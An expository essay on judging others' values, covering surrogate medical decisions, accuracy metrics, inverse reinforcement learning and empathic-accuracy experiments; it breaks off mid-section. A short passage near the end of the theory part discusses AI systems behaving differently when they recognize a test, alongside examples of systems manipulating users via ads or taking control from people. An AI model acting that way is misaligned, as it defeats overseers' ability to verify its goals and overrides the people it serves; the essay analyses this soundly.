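# How accurately people infer other people's values, and what that implies for AI systems and their overseers

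## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is scored

Since the early 1930s, psychologists have studied how accurately people infer what others think, feel, want and care about. Medical researchers study this too, because families often have to decide for patients who cannot speak for themselves. The same question now applies to AI systems, which infer what their users want, and to the people who supervise them, who infer what goals guide the systems' behavior.

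For example, a man is in a coma after a major stroke, a ventilator breathes for him, and he left no written instructions. His doctor asks his daughter whether he would want to stay on the ventilator, and she has to guess. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a research question that describes almost exactly this situation. Surrogates, the people who decide on treatment for patients who cannot, are often daughters. *Cross-sectional survey of surrogate decision-making in Japanese medical practice* cites a study of two Indiana hospitals in which 58.9% of patients had a daughter as surrogate.

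Most statutes specify which question the surrogate must answer. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* sets out the usual order. A written advance directive comes first. Without one, the surrogate makes a "substituted judgment" by reconstructing what the patient would have decided. Only if that is impossible does the surrogate fall back on the patient's best interests. A daughter making a substituted judgment for her father therefore has to predict what he would have chosen, rather than decide what she would choose for herself or what would be good for him, and her prediction can be wrong.

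### Values, preferences, intentions and passing thoughts

She could be trying to predict several things. A value is a lasting, general goal that someone uses to rank options. Her father, for example, may care more about independence than about a long life. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as no ventilator over a ventilator if the coma is permanent. The same value can lead to different preferences. A man who prizes independence might refuse a ventilator because he dreads depending on it, or accept one for three days because it would let him return to his own house.

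An intention is what someone is trying to bring about by an action. Suppose a patient once told a nurse, "No more tubes." He may have meant to rule out life support for good, or he may have wanted to get through that one afternoon in peace. People also have passing thoughts and feelings, such as whatever went through the patient's mind as he watched a friend die in intensive care.

Preferences are the easiest of these to check, because a researcher can offer someone the options and record the choice. A passing thought has to be recorded soon after it occurs. William Ickes, the psychologist behind much of the modern work, films two people talking in a setting such as a waiting room, then has each of them watch the tape and write down what they were thinking and feeling and what they believe the other person was thinking and feeling. Independent raters use a three-point scale to score how closely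 each guess matches what the other person reported, and this match is called empathic accuracy. *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the method and notes that Ickes studies momentary states, while earlier researchers mostly studied lasting traits.

Inferences about intentions are harder to check. A researcher can ask the person what he intended, or watch what he does when his first attempt fails, but by then he may have changed his plan or his account of it. Inferences about values are the hardest to check, because no single choice shows what a person values. Researchers have to ask about values in general terms, which people understand differently.

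### The judge, the target and the answer key

Every study of this kind has a judge, a target and a criterion. The judge is the person or machine that makes the inference, here the daughter. The target is the person or AI system whose mind the judge is inferring, here her father. The criterion is what the researcher scores the judge's answer against, usually the target's own report or choice. Two kinds of machine judge are common. A preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that estimates which treatment a patient would choose. A digital twin is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would.

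In the real hospital case there is no criterion, because nobody can ask the father. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that this is why nearly all the medical studies use hypothetical scenarios. A patient who can still answer says what he would want in a coma, a relative separately predicts his answer, and the researcher compares the two.

The target's own answer is an imperfect standard for scoring accuracy because people do not always know themselves. The therapist Carl Rogers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanted a good therapist to sense meanings of which the client "is scarcely aware". If a therapist does so correctly but the client's questionnaire disagrees, the therapist is scored as wrong.

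People also give different answers at different times. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their answers at least once. These changes were associated with shifts in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis.

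Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often people's broad goals and their choices about particular treatments changed, though one might expect goals to be steadier because lasting is part of what "value" means. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals up to three times over 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings for five of the goals, such as staying independent or being comfortable, but only 61% did for extending life, the goal most relevant to decisions about a ventilator.

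Finally, people sometimes form an answer only when asked. A healthy person who has never thought about ventilators will still choose an option on a questionnaire. In one trial that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who began without a clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their answer later. Wording also matters. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* warns that the studies it reviewed framed their questions differently, so each result should be interpreted in its own context.

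Researchers use self-report anyway, mostly because the alternatives are worse. A friend's opinion of what the father wants is just another judge's guess. But a score against self-report measures how closely the judge's guess matches the father's own answer, and when the two differ, either or both may be wrong.

### Percentages, correlations and chance

The simplest score is the percentage of predictions that match the criterion. It can be interpreted only by comparing it with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. *Accuracy of judging others' traits and states* (Hall, Andrzejewski and colleagues, 2008) gives the standard example: a score of 50% is no better than guessing on a test with two options, but far above chance on a test with six, where chance is about 17%.

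Scores on tests with different numbers of options can be compared using an index by Rosenthal and Rubin, which converts each score into its two-option equivalent. If P is the proportion correct and k is the number of options, the index is P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2)). Answering half the questions correctly on a six-option test gives an index of 0.83, equivalent to 83% correct on a two-option test.

Test designers also choose how hard to make their items. For one well-known test of nonverbal sensitivity, they adjusted the length of the clips until people scored about 75%, because scores halfway between chance and perfect best separate good judges from bad ones. The average score on such a test therefore reflects the designers' target more than human ability.

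When answers lie on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. They can calculate it across targets or across questions. For a correlation across targets, a judge might watch 32 short clips of strangers and rate how extraverted each one is, and r measures how well those ratings line up with the strangers' scores on a personality questionnaire. For a correlation across questions, the judge rates a single person on 41 traits, and r measures how well that profile matches the person's own. Hall and colleagues treat the two as different measures. The distinction matters because a judge can get a good correlation across questions just by knowing that most people rate themselves as more friendly than cruel. That knowledge doesn't help across targets, where the judge has to say who is friendlier than whom.

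Correlations and percentages convert into each other neatly in one special case. If the question has two answers, and both the targets and the judge's predictions split evenly between them, then

agreement = (1 + r) / 2.

A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 60% agreement, and 0.5 to 75%. Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r2 as an effect size statistic*, shows the same relationship starting from the share correct, s, and the share expected by chance, C. The formula (s − C) / (1 − C) gives the judge's improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. With an even split, C is one half and the result is exactly r.

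Trafimow notes that statisticians disagree about how well the conversion works when the split is uneven, and he would not use it when the split is extreme. The split varies widely across real questions. Heart-failure patients divide roughly in half on life-sustaining treatment, but Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. When a split is that uneven, someone can score a high percentage by always guessing the majority answer.

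### Knowing people and knowing this person

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 70 would refuse a treatment and 30 would accept it. A judge who has met none of them would be right 70% of the time by always predicting "refuse". That 70% is the population baseline, the score earned by always predicting the most common answer (or the average answer, if answers are on a scale).

Suppose another judge scores 68%, about the average for relatives across 16 medical studies. As the table shows, that score is not enough to conclude that the judge knows the patients fairly well.

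| Judge | Says "refuse" for | Correct out of 100 | Accepting patients spotted, out of 30 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "refuse" | 100 | 70 | 0 | undefined |
| Says "accept" for 5 patients picked at random | 95 | 68 on average | 1.5 on average | 0 |
| Says "accept" for 30 patients, with some insight | 70 | 68 | 14 | 0.24 |

Two judges have the same score, but one knows nothing about any individual, while the other knows something, having found 14 of the 30 patients who would accept when random picking would have found 9. Neither beats the rule that ignores individuals. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the percentage alone, so a study has to report how the judge did on each possible answer, or at least what the baseline was.

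Lee Cronbach made the general version of this criticism in a 1955 paper that nearly shut the field down. The argument already appears in his 1954 technical report, *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*. Psychologists at the time had a judge fill in a questionnaire as the target would, added up the differences from the target's own answers, and called the total a measure of empathy. Cronbach showed algebraically that the total combines four kinds of error, only some of which concern the target as an individual.

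In another made-up example, the father rates the importance of independence at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. That answer breaks down as follows.

| Part of the father's answer | Points | Cronbach's name for accuracy about it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone's answers to all questions | 5 | Elevation |
| How much higher he marks things in general | +1 | Differential elevation |
| How much higher people in general mark independence | +2 | Stereotype accuracy |
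| What is left over, his own attachment to independence | +2 | Differential accuracy |

A judge who knows people in general but has never met the target would guess 7, the average answer. On most questionnaires, guesses like this add up to a respectable score, even though they reflect no knowledge of the target in particular. Distinctive accuracy is accuracy about how a target differs from the average person. Here, that difference is the 3 points this judge missed.

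The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the criticism to a 1949 test by Dymond, in which two people met briefly, rated themselves and each other on six traits, and then guessed each other's ratings. Someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident can do well on such a test when paired with a Harvard graduate, without any insight into that particular person. So can two people who both tend to choose the middle of the scale. A judge may also project, taking their own view as evidence of someone else's, and will seem perceptive whenever the target agrees with them. Cronbach analysed a related quantity, assumed similarity. In later work, the term usually means the correlation between a judge's own values and those the judge attributes to the target.

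A judge can improve on one component while getting worse on another. One model of personality judgment, which *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* extends, predicts that when people try hard to be accurate, they will notice more of what is unusual about a target, but their judgments will fit the average person less well. Their total score could then stay the same even though they learned a good deal about the target.

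Cronbach also concluded that using real information about individuals can make predictions worse if the predictions vary too widely. His example is a teacher who estimates pupils' IQs. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 16 (the typical distance from the mean) and the teacher's estimates correlate 0.4 with them. If the teacher spreads the estimates as widely as the true scores, Cronbach's formula gives a typical error of about 17.5 points. A colleague who writes down the class average for every pupil has a typical error of 16. The teacher does best by shrinking the estimates toward the average until their standard deviation is 0.4 × 16, or 6.4, which reduces the typical error to about 14.7. The third judge in the table of 100 patients made the same mistake as the teacher. That judge had some insight, but not enough to justify saying "accept" so often.

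Cronbach tried the method on eight candidates for interviewing jobs at Cornell, who had interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to a short questionnaire. They were good at predicting which questions would get high answers overall, but much worse at predicting which candidates would give higher answers than others. Cronbach cautioned that eight people are too few to prove anything, but the same pattern has since appeared in far larger samples.

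Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use a modern version of the same arithmetic. They split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. They then split the lasting part of the deviation into a general tendency to answer high or low and a part specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. In repeated surveys of about 2,000 people, the question-specific part was about 8.5 times as large as the general tendency. At least in those surveys, most of what there is to know about an individual is how that person feels about particular things.

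### How high a score could go

Even a judge who knew the father perfectly would not score 100%, because the father's own answers vary. He might misread the scenario or be in a bad mood that day. Researchers can use retest consistency, which is how often targets give the same answer when asked the same question again, to work out how much this variation lowers the judge's score.

Suppose that the father has a stable preference on a two-way question, and that each time someone asks, he gives the opposite answer with probability e. Two of his answers will agree if both are faithful, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both are slips, which has probability e². So

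retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

If retest agreement is A, the slip probability is e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 80% makes e about 0.11. A judge who always predicted the person's true preference would match the recorded answer whenever that answer was not a slip, which happens with probability 1 − e, or about 89% of the time. Maximum accuracy is 82% when retest agreement is 70%, and 95% when it is 90%.

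A perfect judge could predict the father's answers 89% of the time, even though his own answers match each other only 80% of the time. Comparing two of his answers includes his noise twice, while a perfect judge adds no noise to the comparison. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ratings. It calculates one ceiling for a typical human rater, including that rater's quirks, and a stricter one for an ideal predictor without any. A judge who only equals the target's own consistency may therefore still have room to improve.

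Scores on a scale have the same kind of limit. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains that, in classical test theory, the correlation between a noisy score and the true one equals the square root of the noisy score's reliability, which is roughly its correlation with a repeat measurement. If answers split evenly between two options, 80% retest agreement is a correlation of 0.6. The square root of 0.6 is 0.77, which converts to (1 + 0.77) / 2, or again 89% agreement with the true answers.

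The derivation assumes that the father's slips are independent of each other and that he has not really changed his mind between answers. If he remembers his earlier answer and repeats it to be consistent, his answers look steadier than they are and the ceiling comes out too high. If he has changed his mind, the formula counts the change as noise, and the ceiling comes out too low for a judge who only has to predict what he would say today. Researchers can partly separate slips from real changes of mind by asking the same question twice in one sitting, with other questions in between, because few people change their minds about ventilators within half an hour.

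The calculation also assumes that e is the same for everyone, which is surely false. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models a choice as a comparison of two underlying preferences, each with a random disturbance added. In such a model, people who are nearly indifferent slip often and people with strong views hardly ever do. This unevenness lowers the ceiling. In the extreme case, 60% of patients never waver and 40% answer by coin toss. Retest agreement is still 80%, but a perfect judge also scores only 80%, because it can match the coin-tossers' answers only half the time. Retest agreement of 80% therefore puts the ceiling somewhere between 80% and 89%.

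By the same arithmetic, some of the instability in the review by Murali and colleagues is probably noise. They counted a patient as unstable after any change, and the studies they reviewed asked between two and seven times. If patients with fixed preferences mistakenly gave the opposite answer to a two-way question 11% of the time, about 30% would show at least one change over three rounds, and about 57% over seven. Murali and colleagues did find more instability in studies that asked more often. But noise alone would not vary with patients' health and mood as these changes did.

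Ahn and colleagues measured the noise in a general survey whose participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variation in how people differed from the average answer was stable. Even a perfect judge of these people could therefore expect a correlation of at most the square root of that share, about 0.78, between predicted and actual differences from the average.

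## Theory: why behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

The ceilings above apply to a judge who already knows what the target prefers. Real judges have to infer it, and much of their evidence is behaviour. The daughter, for instance, has watched her father make choices for decades. Computer scientists and psychologists have asked how much such a record could reveal to someone who had seen all of it and reasoned perfectly.

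### Working backwards from choices

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their purchases, by assuming that people buy what they like best. Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer-science version. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and searches for the reward function, in three steps:

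1. Record which options the person had and which she chose.
2. Assume a rule by which she turns her goals into choices.
3. Find the goals that would make the recorded choices likely under that rule.

The usual rule is that people tend to choose what is better for them, with some noise:

P(j) = exp(βUⱼ) / [exp(βU₁) + exp(βU₂) + … + exp(βUₙ)]

P(j) is the probability that she chooses option j, Uⱼ is the value of that option to her, n is the number of options, and exp is the exponential function. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she picks at random. If one of two options is worth one point more to her, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5.

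The last step uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a guess about how much the person likes each thing, then shifts it toward the values that would have made her choice likely. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) works through an example in which someone can take one of three bags, one holding candy A, one candy B and one candy X. Beforehand, the observer thinks each candy has a 40% chance of being worth 2 points to her and a 60% chance of being worth 1. She takes X. With β at 1, the chance that X is worth 2 points to her rises to about 56%. If every bag had contained X, the observer would have learned nothing about X from her choice, and the figure would have stayed at 40%.

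Some ambiguity always remains, but much of it is harmless. Doubling every value and halving β, for example, changes neither the probabilities nor her ranking of the options. Other ambiguity goes away with more data. If someone orders the only boxed lunch with both an eggplant sandwich and a cookie, watching her choose a few more lunches will show which one she wanted. The serious problem comes from having to assume a rule in step 2.

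### The woman who eats cake every night

Suppose a woman says she wants to diet, but eats cake every night. She may love cake and plan well. If cake is worth one point more to her than no cake, and β is 5, the formula predicts that she will eat it on 99.3% of nights, skipping only two or three a year.

She may also want to diet but be weak-willed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d time steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply she discounts the future. Suppose k is 1, and cake gives her 5 points of pleasure at once and 8 points of ill health and regret one step later, leaving her 3 points worse off overall. In the morning, with dessert nine steps away, the pleasure counts for 5/10, or 0.5, and the harm for 8/11, or about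 0.73, so she sincerely resolves to skip it. At the table, the pleasure counts for the full 5 and the harm for only 4. Eating the cake now comes out one point ahead, and she eats it on 99.3% of nights.

Or she may hate cake but almost always choose the option she likes less, which the model represents with a negative β. Suppose cake is worth one point less to her than no cake, and her β is −5. The formula multiplies β by value, so the two minus signs cancel, and she again eats cake on 99.3% of nights.

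| Explanation | Overall value of cake to her | How she chooses | Nights with cake | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cake, plans well | +1 | Favors the better option | 99.3% | Buying cake |
| Wants to diet, weak-willed | −3 | Gives too much weight to the present | 99.3% | Keeping cake out of the house |
| Hates cake, always chooses badly | −1 | Favors the worse option | 99.3% | Overruling her |

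Watching her at dinner for another year would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same behaviour at dinner. Watching her at other times may not settle it either. If she throws the leftovers away at breakfast, that suggests a dieter's remorse, but it is also consistent with her loving cake only when it is fresh.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a reply of this kind is always available, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They call this record her policy, π. A planner, p, is the whole process, including all her biases, that turns her reward function, R, into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit her behavior if p(R) = π.

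Any reward function can fit the woman's behaviour π if it is paired with the right planner. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Her only goal in life might be to collect stamps, if her planner turns every goal into eating cake. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever someone does to help her, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make that action a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

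Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same remedy, measuring the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Unfortunately, three absurd accounts of the woman come very close to that minimum:

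- She has no goals and just does what she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always picks what she wants most.
- At every moment she hates exactly what she is doing, and she always picks what she hates most.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines of code to the policy. An observer who judged them only by simplicity could therefore conclude that the woman never makes a mistake, or that everything she does is a mistake.

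We can reverse any account that fits a person's behavior, even a sensible one, by putting a minus sign in front of both the goals and the planner. In the reversed account, she has the opposite goals but acts against them. This account predicts exactly the same behavior and is almost exactly as short, so simplicity cannot determine whether she wants to be healthy or ill.

These results assume a programming language in which operations like "take the maximum" and "reverse the sign" are short. Someone could design a language in which the right account had the shortest program, but they would have to know the right account first. The method still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

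Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include that difference. The conjecture is plausible, but a good theory of human error might be surprisingly short. Even then, the sensible account would be the same length as its mirror image.

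### How people infer goals anyway

Experiments suggest that people infer each other's goals roughly as the three steps describe. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told the viewers that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall stood between the alien and goals A and B, with a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the alien walked around the wall instead, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even if its latest step pointed equally toward both.

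Baker and colleagues then calculated the same probabilities with the noisy-choice formula and Bayes' rule. Their best model, which let aliens occasionally change goals, correlated 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model in which each alien kept a single goal. But a simple rule, that an alien is heading for whatever it last stepped toward, reached 0.96, so this experiment is weak evidence that people do anything more sophisticated.

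A later experiment in the same paper is better evidence. In it, 23 people watched an alien take one or more routes to a goal, then predicted its route from a new starting point. The predictions of a model that allowed for planned stops along the way correlated at 0.96 with theirs, compared with 0.54 for an extension of the crude rule.

Jern and colleagues tested preferences in the same way. They gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made between bags of candy or between sets of electric shocks. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for candy X, or a tolerance for shock X. The rank correlation between their average order and the model's was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. The shock result is weaker than the correlation suggests, because for 21 of the 39 students analyzed in that group, a rule based on a single feature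 of the choice, such as how many shocks it involved, did at least as well as the model.

In another of their experiments, 30 people judged that making the same choice repeatedly was stronger evidence of a preference than making it once. This judgment makes sense only if choices are noisy, because someone who always picks her favorite reveals nothing new by picking it again.

People can even allow for weakness of will. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three outings in which someone ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, she took a long detour that kept her away from a tempting donut shop. Just over half (54%) concluded that she preferred the café. The margin of error includes an even split, but if people had only counted visits, nearly all would have said she preferred donuts. The researchers' model, which included temptation, gave a 59% probability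 that she preferred the café. Without temptation, the model's best explanation was that she preferred donuts and the café trip was noise.

These correlations measure how closely people's inferences match a model's, not how accurate those inferences are in the sense of the previous section. The aliens had no goals, and nobody asked a real candy-chooser what she liked. Both the people and the model could be wrong about a real person.

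Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must be relying on something besides behavior and simplicity. They call this "normative assumptions", meaning shared beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Baker and colleagues list some that their viewers probably made about the aliens in the mazes, such as that the aliens would rather not walk farther than necessary.

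A human judge can draw such assumptions from her own mind, because it works roughly like the target's. She knows how tempting cake is at nine in the evening because it has tempted her. But relying on her own mind leads to projection when the target differs from her, an error that psychologists have measured directly. And people who share assumptions will agree with each other whether or not the assumptions are true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior.

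### Replies to the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". It shows that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to infer someone's goals, and researchers have responded by adding something else to the inference.

One response is to build assumptions about human error into the inference. Evans and colleagues' program estimates a person's false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation along with her preferences. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners who think a limited distance ahead, act, and then plan again. This lets the system infer what someone was trying to do even when she failed.

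Even knowing the type of error may not be enough to infer what someone values. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents with time preferences like those of the weak-willed dieter and found that behavior generally does not contain enough information to work out what such an agent ought to do. The cake example gives some idea why. At the table, the woman eats the cake if the pleasure exceeds half the later cost. If the pleasure is 5, she eats it whether the later cost is 8, which would make the diet a good idea, or 4, which would make it a bad one.

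The assumptions about error can also be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still produces a well-defined reward function in that case, but it may not be the person's own. An observer who assumes that the woman plans well will get a precise estimate of how much she loves cake, and the calculation may give no sign that she is on a diet.

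Another approach is to use cases where people's goals are known to learn how they err. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks with known rewards and training a system to infer rewards directly from behavior. For instance, researchers could pay people to reach the exit of a maze and record their wrong turns. This seems like real progress because it replaces guesswork about human error with data. But it works only if people err in the same way when nobody knows their goals, and they may err differently when choosing dessert at home than when solving a maze for money.

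The most obvious reply is to listen to the woman, who said she wanted to diet. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a plan in which an AI system infers its user's preferences from both what she says and what she does, and asks clarifying questions as it helps her. In practice this would help a great deal. If she says she would be grateful to find no cake in the house, it becomes much more likely that she wants to diet but is weak-willed.

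Formally, though, speaking is one more kind of behavior. "I want to diet" could be sincere, or it could be what she says to please her doctor. Her words count as evidence because listeners assume that people mostly mean what they say and mostly know what they want. This is reasonable but still an assumption, and people's reports of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

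### When judge and target are different kinds of mind

A machine has no experience of temptation, so it has to get its assumptions about people from its programmers or from human data. Language models seem to absorb many of these assumptions from human writing. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation. The models predicted people's actual choices poorly because they expected too much rationality. Humans tend to make the same assumption when they interpret each other, and the models' inferences from other people's choices correlated highly with those that humans drew. A model and a human observer could therefore agree that someone who eats cake loves it, and both be wrong.

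A machine can also change the behavior it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative ads, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like what they bought. They also argue that a robot that correctly recognized a person's irrationality and best served her preferences would take control away from her.

The assumptions people use to judge each other may fail when they judge an AI system, because it may not find the same things tempting or tiring and may understand the world differently from any person. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that even if observers knew what rewards an AI system was pursuing, its past behavior might fit several different beliefs about how its actions affect the world. The paper therefore analyzes the set of actions the system might take in a new situation, instead of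 trying to predict a single one.

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Proofs that behavior can identify an agent's goals typically assume that the agent acts the same way however the observer collects the data, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Without that assumption, a limited number of observations may not be enough to identify the goals. A dietitian would have the same problem if the woman ate cake only when he was away, because his notes would fit both a woman who had lost her taste for cake and one who was hiding that she still liked it.

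Unlike the daughter at the bedside, people who oversee AI systems can examine the mechanism that produces the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will.

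If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to find out whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But they would first have to establish that the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represented that chance, and in a brain or a trained neural network the variables have no labels.

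## Laboratory tests of reading thoughts and feelings

William Ickes, who devised the standard test of empathic accuracy, had been an English major. In an interview with Bye (2011), he described his early experiments as little dramas in which he put two people together, eavesdropped, and let their personalities write the script. For about ten years he measured behavior such as how much people smiled and how close together they sat. Then he realized he was missing what went on in their heads and began asking them.

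### How the test works

Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues used the method with 155 couples in Belgium who had been together for 12 years on average (*Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, 2016).

1. The couple spent 11 minutes discussing a sore point in their relationship, in a laboratory furnished as a living room, while a camera recorded them.
2. The partners then sat apart and watched the film. It paused every 90 seconds, and each partner typed what he or she had been thinking and feeling in the ten seconds before the pause.
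3. At the same pauses, each partner typed a guess about what the other had been thinking and feeling.
4. Four raters compared each guess with the other partner's own report. They gave it 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content.

The score is the percentage of possible points earned. An 11-minute film with a pause every 90 seconds allows seven guesses about thoughts, worth up to 14 points in total. A man who earns 3 points scores 21%, which is about average. Men in the study averaged 20.3% for their partners' thoughts and women averaged 19.3%. Both averaged a little over 21% for feelings.

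He could have earned his 3 points with one exact guess and one near miss, or with three near misses and no exact guesses, so his score doesn't mean that he read one thought in five correctly.

A guess can earn partial credit without being very close to what the person reported. *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) describes a student who wrote of being "BORED!" at one point in a conversation. A guess of "bored and uncomfortable" earned 2 points; a guess that the student was calm and just listening, with no emotion, earned 1; and a guess of "interested" earned none.

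In Hall and Schmid Mast's version of the method, many judges assess the same strangers. They filmed pairs of students arguing about the most influential movies of the past ten years and offered $2 to whoever got more favorites onto a joint list. Then 197 other students went through 16 clips, each about half a minute long, and guessed what one of the two people in each clip had been thinking or feeling at the end of it.

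Because judges can write anything, chance accuracy can't be calculated from a fixed number of options. Researchers instead estimate it by scoring each guess against a thought from a different moment. Ickes puts this baseline at about 5%. In Hall and Schmid Mast's study, guesses scored this way earned 1.89 points out of 32, or 6%, while guesses scored against the correct thought earned 6.87, or 21%.

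The baseline can be much higher when all the targets are talking about the same thing. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues showed 161 students interviews with women who had recently had their first baby. The students' guesses about what the women were thinking scored 24% on average. Guesses scored 20% when paired with a thought from another moment in the same woman's interview, and 17% when paired with a different woman's thought. Most of the students' accuracy therefore came from knowing what new mothers generally think. The researchers scored only 192 mismatched pairs of each kind, so the 20% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, about as large as the gap between it and the students' 24%.

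### Strangers, friends and couples

Ickes told Bye that strangers average about 20% accuracy at reading thoughts and feelings, that close friends average about 30%, and that married couples do as well as friends or slightly better. Writers on the subject often quote these figures.

Studies that directly compared different kinds of pairs support the order. Lewis and colleagues summarize two of them. Stinson and Ickes (1992) found that male friends read each other more accurately than male strangers did. Thomas and Fletcher (2003) found that dating partners were more accurate than friends, who were more accurate than strangers.

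The percentages themselves are less dependable. Hall and Schmid Mast's judges averaged 28% when they saw the full videos and guessed both thoughts and feelings. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), 326 white American students judged interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East and averaged only 9%. Both groups were judging strangers. The Belgian couples scored about 20%, lower than the first group, but this doesn't show that they knew each other less well than strangers do.

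Differences in method probably explain much of this. Hodges and Kezer's raters used a stricter scale, on which a guess earned full marks only if it included every element of the thought and nothing incorrect. The Belgian couples were arguing, and their film paused at fixed times, whereas Ickes usually lets targets stop the film wherever they remember having a distinct thought. Distinct thoughts may be easier to guess. Ickes's 20% and 30% are a rough guide to what his method tends to produce, and scores from different laboratories can't safely be compared.

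### Why friends do better

Stinson and Ickes tested whether friends read each other well because they have similar personalities, talk more, or know more about each other's lives. The friends they filmed talked more than the strangers and were more alike in sociability, but neither difference explained their greater accuracy. Their advantage came mainly from reading thoughts about other places and times. If one man mentions last weekend and starts thinking about a party, a friend who was there can guess what he has in mind.

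People can build up some of this knowledge within minutes. In a 1999 experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, Gesn and Ickes showed judges a film of someone discussing a personal problem, either in its original order or with the segments scrambled. Judges who saw the original order were more accurate about thoughts that fit the conversation, but not about thoughts that had wandered off the subject.

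Knowing someone for a long time doesn't always help either. Hancock and Ickes (1996), in *Empathic Accuracy*, had one person listen in while a friend talked with a stranger. The listener read the friend no more accurately than the stranger in the conversation did, or than another stranger who was listening in. Perhaps an old friend's knowledge rarely helps with what two people discuss when they have just met. The daughter in the hospital has known her father for decades, but that may not help much if they never talked about illness.

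Empathic accuracy tends to decline in long marriages, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Ickes's research.

### Words, voice and face

Many people think we read others' minds, and especially their feelings, through body language. Hall and Schmid Mast asked 19 adults who were not psychologists what nonverbal cues express. Ten said feelings more than thoughts, and the other nine said both equally.

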